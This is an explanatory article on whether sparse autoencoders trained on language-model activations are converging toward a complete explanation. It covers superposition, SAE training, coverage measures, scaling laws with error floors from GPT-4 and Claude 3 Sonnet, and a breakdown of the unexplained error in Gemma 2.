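# Are sparse autoencoders converging on a complete explanation of language models, or have they stalled?

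## What sparse autoencoders do and what complete explanation would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can read. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and is the main form of an older technique called sparse dictionary learning. Researchers hope that a large enough dictionary of readable parts would completely explain what a model computes. Whether research is approaching that goal or has stalled depends a good deal on what counts as explained.

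### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. This vector contains several hundred numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. In many layers, its individual positions are called neurons, and the obvious way to interpret an activation is to look at one neuron at a time.

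Explaining a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because single neurons respond to unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or structure that the model itself is thought to use, for instance "this text is in French". On this account, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,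 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

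Superposition causes interference, since activity in one direction looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of +1 means that only the first is on, and −1 that only the second is. The only ambiguous value is 0, which occurs both when the two features are on and when they are off. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, both are on with probability p², and a decoder that cuts off at zero recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 1%. The best purely linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are, so it takes both rarity and a non-linear step to make superposition workable.

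If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, a pigeonhole argument that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition in a large model, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how far their toy-model results would generalize.

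### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If activations really are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this with two steps, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as follows for an activation x:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

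ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The vector z has one entry for each dictionary entry, or latent, and the columns of W_dec hold the latents' directions. The number of latents is the width of the dictionary. It is normally far larger than the number of dimensions in x: Bricken and colleagues went up to 256 times as many. The average number of latents active on one token is L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Training minimises

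‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latents' values times a chosen weight λ, which pushes most latents to zero.

Many papers call latents "features", but it helps to keep the terms separate because researchers dispute whether the latents an SAE learns match the features the model uses.

One dictionary small enough to check by hand has three latents in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Its encoder uses the same directions and no biases, and the data are the four activations (5, 0), (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (−5, 0).

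- For (5, 0) the first latent takes the value 5 and the others 0. The reconstruction is exact.
- For (3, 4) the first latent takes 3 and the second 4. The reconstruction is exact again, with two latents active.
- For (−3, −4) the third latent takes 5, and 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) gives back (−3, −4).
- For (−5, 0) the third latent takes 3, which yields (−1.8, −2.4). The squared error is 3.2² + 2.4² = 16.

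Five latents fire over four tokens, so L0 is 1.25. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. The four activations have mean (0, 0) and each has squared length 25, so FVU is 16/100 = 0.16. An FVU of 0 would mean perfect reconstruction.

The variants in use differ mainly in how they select active latents. The λ‖z‖₁ term penalizes larger values even when the right latents are active, so the SAE learns values that are too small. In the example, an encoder bias of −1 imitates this effect by making every active latent 1 too small, which raises FVU to 0.21. JumpReLU avoids the problem by giving each latent a learned threshold, below which it is zero and above which it keeps its full value, and by penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes. TopK, the variant of Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty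 and keeps the k largest latents on each token, so the researcher sets L0 directly.

| Encoder | Width | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| TopK, k = 1, with (−1, 0) added | 4 | 1 | 0.09 |
| TopK, k = 1, with (0.6, 0.8) added as well | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the dictionary has a separate latent for the activation (3, 4), which the three-latent version had broken into 3 parts of one direction and 4 of another. This removes the error but loses the information that the activation was a combination. The ordinary sparsity penalty also favors the merged latent, since the penalty is 7λ for two latents at 3 and 4 but only 5λ for the merged one. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per token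 can reconstruct everything perfectly while having no structure of interest.

Bricken and colleagues kept the SAE's encoder simple because they worried that stronger sparse recovery algorithms might find features the model itself cannot access. The encoder closely resembles a layer of the model, so its abilities should be similar. This argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that it has not been settled empirically.

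Two results from 2023 raised hopes for the method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found that latents from small models were easier to describe than neurons or principal components, although this advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. They concluded that a scalable method without labels could resolve superposition. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, including one that fired mostly on Arabic script, which had no single corresponding neuron.

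### Splice tests and linear probes

FVU measures only how far the reconstructed vector is from the original, so it gives a large error in an unimportant direction more weight than a small error in an important one. The splice test instead measures how much worse the model predicts the next token in ordinary text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer and the remaining layers run on it.

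Turning that loss into a percentage can mislead, because the result depends on what counts as 0%. A common scale puts 100% at the untouched model and 0% at a model whose activation at that layer has been set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this scale. They preferred to measure the loss in training compute. With the same dictionary's reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Other researchers set 0% by substituting the average activation instead of zeros, so their percentages are not comparable with those from the first scale.

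The main alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, which is simpler. To test whether activations carry the property "in French", researchers label texts as French or not and fit a weight for each entry in the activation vector so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The labels are necessary because they define the property the probe is trained to detect. An SAE needs no labels because it is trained to reconstruct the activation itself, so it can in principle find properties that nobody thought to name. But its latents come without descriptions, so a person, or now often another language model, has to read the texts on which a latent fires and propose one.

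In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish finding roles for a network's components from finding components for roles chosen in advance, as probes do. Only the first approach can lead to a complete explanation, because nobody has a complete list of roles. A successful probe also shows only that information is present in the activation, not whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a chess study in which probes on an untrained, randomly initialised network still scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could castle, probably because castling rights correlate with the move number.

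### Four measures of coverage

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. No experiment measures this directly. Researchers instead report coverage, the share of a model that is explained, which they measure in at least four ways.

Variance reconstructed is 1 − FVU. The splice test measures model performance preserved. To measure known concepts found, researchers need a list of labelled concepts. Gao and colleagues, for example, used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and searched for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. They conceded that this relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. Computation traced is the share of the influence from input to output that passes through latents rather than through the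 leftover error. Researchers estimate it with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate what a model component computes.

An activation of just two numbers, a and b, can show how these standards differ. Suppose that a has variance 99 but no later layer uses it, while b has variance 1 and determines whether the next word is "he" or "she". A dictionary that captures only a reconstructs 99% of the variance but fails the splice test, because the model loses the information it needs to choose the pronoun. A dictionary that captures only b passes the test perfectly, even though it reconstructs just 1% of the variance. Now suppose that b is the sum of two concepts, "the name is a woman's" and "the text has mentioned a queen", and that the dictionary represents this sum with one latent. It still passes the splice test perfectly, but neither concept has its own latent. Even a dictionary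 that separated the concepts would not show how earlier layers computed them.

In real dictionaries, too, variance explained can be a poor guide to how well an SAE preserves the model's output. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary SAE gave 593 latents to a cluster around a high-variance direction, but scrambling that direction on every token except the first barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output, and also later activations, gave the same direction two latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries with L0 of 80 and 160 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The extra active latents barely changed the variance explained but generally improved results on the splice test.

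The gap between explaining variance and recovering concepts is easiest to see when the right answer is known. Shi and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of SAE, with exactly 3,200 latents, explained 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a latent pointing roughly the same way. The test is hard and perhaps unfair, because the directions were drawn at random, without the correlations and hierarchies of real language. Other designs recovered up to 43%. The chess study, which is closer to practice, rated how well single latents classified known properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had recovered only part of the available information in usable form.

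Published figures for the "unexplained" share of a model measure different things. Some are shares of variance, others of traced influence, and others of prompts for which the researchers judged their own explanation satisfying. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody can convert one kind of figure into another.

### What each answer would look like in data

*Convergence* means that the remainder shrinks towards zero as dictionaries grow, while the latents stay stable and useful. Suppose FVU starts at 0.40 and halves with each tenfold increase in width at a fixed L0. It would fall to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05. L0 has to stay fixed because more active latents lower the error trivially. A falling FVU is not enough, as the five-latent dictionary above shows with its FVU of 0. The latents would also have to be useful and reappear when the training is repeated or the width changes.

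*A ceiling* means that the remaining error flattens despite more resources. The floor is the error that a fitted scaling curve predicts would remain however wide the dictionary became. If the floor were 0.20 and each step up in width halved the error above it, FVU would run 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.225. Slow convergence can look similar at first. If there were no floor and each step removed a quarter of the whole error, FVU would begin 0.40, 0.30, 0.225. Two points cannot distinguish these cases, and three can only if the measurements are precise. Any floor is therefore an extrapolation beyond the widths that anyone has trained, and it applies only to the method that produced the curve.

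How much a ceiling on explained variance would matter depends on what is in the unexplained remainder. Gao and colleagues suggested that part of it might be unstructured noise, which no dictionary could compress. If the remainder were all noise, a dictionary could explain well under 100% of the variance and still contain everything the model uses. But if the remainder has structure that does not fit a sparse list of directions, the explanation is incomplete, and a wider dictionary of the same kind may never capture what is missing.

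*A stall* means that the scores improve while usefulness does not. Newer dictionaries would have lower FVU, better splice test results and latents that are easier to describe, but would do no better than older dictionaries or a linear probe on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar text or finding a flaw that another team has planted in a model. Dictionaries could stall in this sense while still converging in variance. They could also be useful despite a ceiling in variance, since a dictionary that misses a fifth of the variance may still contain the one latent an investigator needs.

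## GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet: what larger dictionaries gained

SAEs first succeeded on small models, so it was unclear whether they would work on the models people actually use. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic trained dictionaries thousands of times wider than the 4,096-latent one of Bricken and colleagues, OpenAI on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet. As the dictionaries grew, error fell predictably and the number of recognisable concepts increased. Both teams also found gaps. More computing power would probably close some of them, but at least one seems likely to remain.

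### The GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They wanted a layer rich in features but not yet specialised for choosing the next token.

The main engineering obstacle was dead latents, which stop firing during training and contribute nothing afterwards. The team counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of latents died. Two changes cut this to 7% in the largest dictionary. The team initialized each latent's encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, and added a training term that used the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Shi and colleagues point out that a low death rate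 shows only that the dictionary is in use, which leaves open whether the live latents match the model's features.

In the splice test, this dictionary raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so this doesn't mean that nine-tenths of GPT-4's ability had gone, but the decline is still large for a substitution at a single layer. Explaining the whole model would require substitutions at every layer, and the errors could compound.

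Lower FVU did at least come with better predictions. On GPT-2 small, a much older OpenAI model, the team held L0 fixed and varied only the width. The damage in the splice test followed a power law in FVU, meaning that each doubling of FVU multiplied the damage by a fixed factor. Wider dictionaries also generally had better single-latent classifiers for the 61 labelled tasks, and simple text patterns described their latents more accurately.

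Gao and colleagues found that a large fraction of randomly sampled latent activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They thought that better techniques and greater scale might fix this. They also trained the autoencoders on passages of only 64 tokens, which they said might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### A scaling law with a floor

To see where wider dictionaries were heading, the team trained many smaller ones until they stopped improving and fitted a formula to the results. In the notation of *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a later study of how such laws vary between layers, the formula is

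L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here L is FVU, n is the width and k is L0. The first term is the error that extra width can remove. A(k) sets its size, and α(k) sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. The second term, B(k), is the floor, the error that remains however large n gets. A, α and B all depend on how many latents may fire on each token.

For k = 128, the constants that Gao and colleagues published give A = 2.14, α = 0.22 and B = 0.18. Doubling the width then removes about 14% of the first term, and halving that term takes a dictionary roughly 23 times as wide. Extra latents help less when fewer of them can fire at once. At k = 32, α is only 0.16, so halving the term takes a dictionary about 71 times as wide.

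| Width | FVU from the law, L0 = 32 | FVU from the law, L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The plotted fit covers widths on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the lower rows are extrapolations. If the extrapolations hold, the floor accounts for about three-quarters of the error at 16 million latents and L0 = 128, and increasing the width to a billion latents would lower FVU by only about 0.03. Letting more latents fire lowers the floor slowly, from 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.16 at k = 512. The law applies only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

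Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor. A pure power law is a straight line on log-log axes, but their results bent away from the line, and adding a constant for the floor improved the fit substantially. *The Geometric Wall* also reports that the first version of the law had no floor, and that the team added one when a broader range of widths revealed the flattening.

B(k) in *The Geometric Wall* is better read as the level of unexplained variance at which SAEs trained in this way seem to be flattening out, at widths somebody might conceivably build. The paper defines it as the variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0, which is a stronger claim than the fit supports. An unlimited dictionary can reconstruct everything with one active latent, so the true floor for dictionaries in general is zero, even at k = 1.

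Even that level is uncertain. The same study has a second law, for the lowest error obtainable with a given amount of compute:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

C is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of what it took to train GPT-4. This floor is 0.09, about half the floor in the first law, and no value of k between 32 and 512 makes the two floors agree. The error also approaches this floor much more slowly, since halving the error above it takes about 3,800 times the compute. A dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an FVU of about 0.15. Gao and colleagues were wary of this second law because it compares dictionaries of different widths, and a wider one reaches a low error more easily. Still, the disagreement between the laws shows that the evidence for any particular floor is weak, although the evidence that the error flattens is good.

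At a fixed L0, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same FVU, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. A dictionary width that reaches a given FVU on today's model would therefore probably leave a higher FVU on its larger successor.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the missing boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) focused more on which concepts a dictionary contains. The Anthropic team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized production model at the time. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. This shared lower bound doesn't show how much variance the extra width captured.

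The number of live latents also grew more slowly than the width of the dictionaries. About 2% of the latents were dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, a twelvefold increase for a 32-fold increase in width.

It was easy to tell what many of the live latents responded to. One latent in the widest dictionary fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When they set this latent to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the latent's direction affects what the model does, rather than merely correlating with the topic.

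Widening the dictionary produced two kinds of new latent. Some subdivided existing latents, as when a single "San Francisco" latent in the narrowest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. Others represented new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents in the two wider dictionaries for which the team found no nearby counterpart in the narrowest. Only the second kind clearly adds to the concepts found, but a count of latents includes both.

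Templeton and colleagues therefore looked for concepts by name. They gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict, since "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed and "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

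The 34-million-latent dictionary had no dedicated latents for some of what Claude 3 Sonnet knew. The model could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The missing information may still have been in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can together identify a concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to pick out New York City without a latent for the city itself.

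### What a rare concept costs

Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

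The threshold turned out to be quite regular. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

This is about one mention in a million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and about one in 12 million for the widest. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

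They tentatively explain this with Zipf's law, which says that in many collections the millionth most common item is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary assigns its latents to the most common concepts first, then a dictionary with ten times as many live latents will include concepts ten times as rare.

By this rule, a dictionary needs on the order of a billion live latents before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens is likely to get its own. If 65% of latents died, as in Anthropic's widest dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion latents in total. At OpenAI's death rate of 7%, it would need about 1.1 billion.

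The training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it. A billion live latents is about 83 times as many as Anthropic had, so training them would take about 83 times as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would grow by a factor of 83 × 83, or about 7,000. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used.

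The rule has two weaknesses. The team measured frequency by searching for the concept's name, which overcounts names with other meanings, such as "lead". They also trained the dictionaries on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two datasets. A concept might lack a latent because it was too rare in the SAE's training data, or because it was too rare in Sonnet's for the model to form a distinct feature, in which case no dictionary would find one. The boroughs are partial evidence for the first explanation, since Sonnet could name them, but it might do so without having a separate direction for each.

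Templeton and colleagues believed they were far from finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. They had no estimate of the total and no way to recognise a complete set. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

### Open dictionaries and the data law of 2026

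Dictionaries for open models have stayed smaller. OpenAI published a viewer for its 16-million-latent dictionary but released complete dictionaries only for open models. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the model card for Google's open collection of the same name, lists dictionaries of up to about 1 million latents for three layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Google trained them on 16 billion tokens. Later releases have mainly covered more models and layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

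The Qwen3 collection of He and colleagues follows the same pattern. The "millions" of latents in its title are summed over many layers, and each dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B has only about 16,000 or 65,000. Greater width did not always help. For the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, the wider dictionaries performed less consistently in the splice test than the narrower ones at the same L0. In one early layer, they also explained unusually little variance.

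He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries broke stable features into fragments. Poor training could also explain the result. The team used the same learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for every dictionary, but Gao and colleagues had found that the largest workable rate falls as dictionaries get wider. The result is a reason not to assume that wider dictionaries are better, but it isn't strong evidence of a ceiling.

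Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the effects of width and data more carefully. They trained SAEs of four widths on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an average of 32 latents active per token. Within each comparison, every SAE processed the same total number of activations, but some were trained only on new activations while others reused a small set up to 128 times. The results at the largest total, 1.28 billion activations, were as follows.

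| Width | Best variance explained | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160–320 million |

The last column gives the number of distinct activations a dictionary needed to come within half a percentage point of its best score. Beyond that point, repeating old activations worked nearly as well as generating new ones. Each doubling of width roughly doubled the number needed, which was between 1,250 and 2,500 distinct activations per latent. This fits Templeton and colleagues' assumption that data must grow in proportion to width.

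Repeating activations cannot add a concept that the stock lacks. If a concept appears with probability p, and activations are independent of one another, a stock of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For the once-in-a-billion concept and a stock of 160 million, that is about 85%. A stock can therefore be large enough for the best reconstruction score and still contain no examples of most very rare concepts.

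To compare the two constraints, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a law for the share of variance explained:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N^(−0.477)

D is the width, and N is the number of activations after a discount for repeats. The law reproduces the measured scores when D is in thousands and N is in millions. In those units, the widest dictionary loses about 0.03 from limited width and about 0.015 from limited data. Both losses are small compared with the 0.24 that the law leaves unexplained even with unlimited width and data.

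That floor is close to the 0.20 that OpenAI's law gives for GPT-4 at the same L0, but the models and layers differ, so this may be a coincidence. Koriagin and colleagues also trained each dictionary only once and extrapolated from widths that span a factor of eight. But a version of their law fitted to the three narrower dictionaries predicted the fourth's score at the largest training total.

In a side experiment, a JumpReLU dictionary with only 32,000 latents explained 76.3% of the variance, slightly more than the supposed ceiling of 76.0%, but with about 100 latents active per token instead of 32. The ceiling therefore depends on the level of sparsity and is not a fixed property of Llama's activations. Researchers can reduce the error by accepting explanations with more parts, although OpenAI's law suggests that the returns diminish there too.

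### Limits of cost and limits of principle

The shortage of rare concepts seems to come from limited resources. The relation between concept frequency and dictionary width held across all three of Anthropic's dictionaries, with no sign that there were few concepts left to find. At 1,250 activations per latent, however, a billion latents would need 1.25 trillion distinct activations. Each activation in Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small model, takes 8 kilobytes, so storing them would take about 10 petabytes for one layer. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates from a pattern that Koriagin and colleagues measured at no more than 128,000 latents.

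Better methods can reduce these compute and storage requirements. OpenAI eliminated most dead latents, which had been one source of waste. Reusing activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 at the largest training total, but didn't reduce the number of training steps. Researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed mixtures of experts, in which each activation passes through only a small part of a much larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues considered some such improvement essential because, without one, covering every layer would take an infeasible amount of compute.

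The limit on explained variance is of a different sort, because the fitted laws imply that increasing width and data will not remove it. The laws do not show what the remaining variance contains, or whether it has geometric structure that a sparse list of directions represents poorly.

The two limits are largely independent. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to average variance, so a dictionary could gain many such concepts with little change in its FVU. Wider dictionaries may therefore continue to gain concepts after the FVU curve flattens, and a growing list of concepts is poor evidence that the unexplained variance will soon disappear.

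Templeton and colleagues named another obstacle that a larger budget would not remove. They believe large models often spread a feature over several layers, so no single layer contains all of it. Working on the residual stream helps, because it adds up the contributions of all earlier layers. But a dictionary trained on activations from the middle of the model, however wide it is, cannot recover any part of the feature that later layers contribute.

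## Gemma 2: what the unexplained part contains

Scaling laws estimate the variance that wide dictionaries leave unexplained as a single number. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) splits that variance into parts, mainly for Google's Gemma 2 models. Some of it probably consists of features that a wider dictionary would learn. Another part hardly shrank as the dictionaries grew, at least in the two middle layers the team studied most closely.

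### Splitting the error

For most experiments, the team used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B), and from a similar collection, Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. The team fitted regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the fits on the other 97,000.

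The SAE's error on an activation x is e = x − SAE(x). The team looked for the linear map B that best predicts this error from x, and used it to divide the error in two:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

A small example shows why this division might be informative. Suppose an activation has two entries, each holding one feature, and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The activation (5, 2) then leaves an error of (0, 2). The error always equals the second entry, so a linear map of the activation predicts it perfectly. Suppose instead that the dictionary also has a latent for the second feature, but a threshold sets values below 1 to zero. If the feature takes the values 0, 0.5 and 2 equally often, the errors are 0, 0.5 and 0, and the best straight line explains only about 8% of their variance. Features missing from the dictionary should therefore leave mostly linear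 error, while features it has but handles badly should leave mostly nonlinear error.

Comparing dictionaries of different widths splits the linear error further. A missing feature stops adding to the error once a wider dictionary learns it, so the team attributed the part of the linear error that shrinks with width to features not yet learned. The rest of the linear error would remain at any width. To account for it, they modelled an activation as

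x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Here the yᵢ are feature directions and the wᵢ are their strengths, most of them zero. Dense(x) is whatever doesn't fit a sparse sum, such as noise or features that don't lie along single directions. An SAE can't reproduce Dense(x) with a few dozen active latents, but a linear map isn't limited to sparse sums and may capture much of it.

Superposition blurs this division because a linear map can read features that share dimensions only imperfectly, so part of what a missing feature contributes ends up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating errors of known composition. In simulations built from a real SAE's output, their estimates closely tracked the amounts of noise they had added, with correlations of 0.98 for noise in the activation and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction. But when they built artificial activations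 from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the linear map failed to recover everything that was missing, even with no noise. Random directions imitate a language model's features poorly, so this failure doesn't invalidate the method. Still, the nonlinear error is best treated as an upper limit on the error that the SAE itself introduces, since it may also contain missing features.

### How predictable the error is

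A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The fit was worse in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few.

We would expect roughly this if the error were a sum of sparse features. For example, two features at right angles might each be either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The possible vectors are then (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with squared lengths 0, 4, 9 and 13. In each case, the squared length is exactly twice the first entry plus three times the second. If the directions overlap or the strengths vary, the match is only approximate.

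For Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents, the activation vector was a much better predictor of the error's length than the vector's own length, the number of active latents or the model's loss on that token. The identity of the token was a better predictor than the activation vector only in the first few layers.

Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder. The linear map explained between 15 and 72% of the variance, and less in wider dictionaries and at higher L0. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, so the team checked whether the map was merely stretching them. If it were, the cosine between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

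Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is predictable. But their percentages are averages over the vector's entries, and Shi and colleagues warn that such an average may not equal the predictable share of the total error. For example, if one entry has variance 9 and is 20% predictable, and another has variance 1 and is 80% predictable, the average is 50%, but only 26% of the total variance is predictable.

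Larger dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant accurately predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token. This held across dictionaries from 16,000 to 1 million latents, though the predictions were less accurate when the two widths were far apart. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

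This means new designs can be tested with less compute, because a small dictionary shows where a large one will have high error. But it gives less reason to expect wider dictionaries to fix the remaining error. The same tokens stayed difficult as dictionaries widened, though somewhat less so. If most of the remaining error came from specific missing concepts, one might expect the set of difficult tokens to change as wider dictionaries learned those concepts.

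### The width curve for layer 20

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues chose the SAE of each width whose L0 was closest to 60 and fitted this curve:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

W is the width. They then added the linear prediction of the error to each SAE's reconstruction and measured the share still unexplained. This nonlinear share was roughly the same at every width, so they fitted a constant of 0.122 to it. The two fits give the following breakdown.

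| Width | FVU | Features not yet learned | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 million | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 16 million | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Unlimited | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Each doubling of width removes about 20% of the error in the third column, so halving that error takes a dictionary about 9 times as wide. By Gao and colleagues' law, halving the error on GPT-4 took a dictionary about 23 times as wide at an L0 of 128. Widening the dictionary is therefore more effective on this smaller model, but there is less error left for it to remove. Features not yet learned make up 40% of the unexplained variance at 16,384 latents but only 15% at 1 million, where the nonlinear error makes up more than half.

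The team had SAEs at seven widths, from 16,000 to 1 million latents, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The split between the third and fourth columns is also partly extrapolated, even in the upper rows, because it depends on where the curve would level off. The total and the nonlinear share are more reliable within the measured range.

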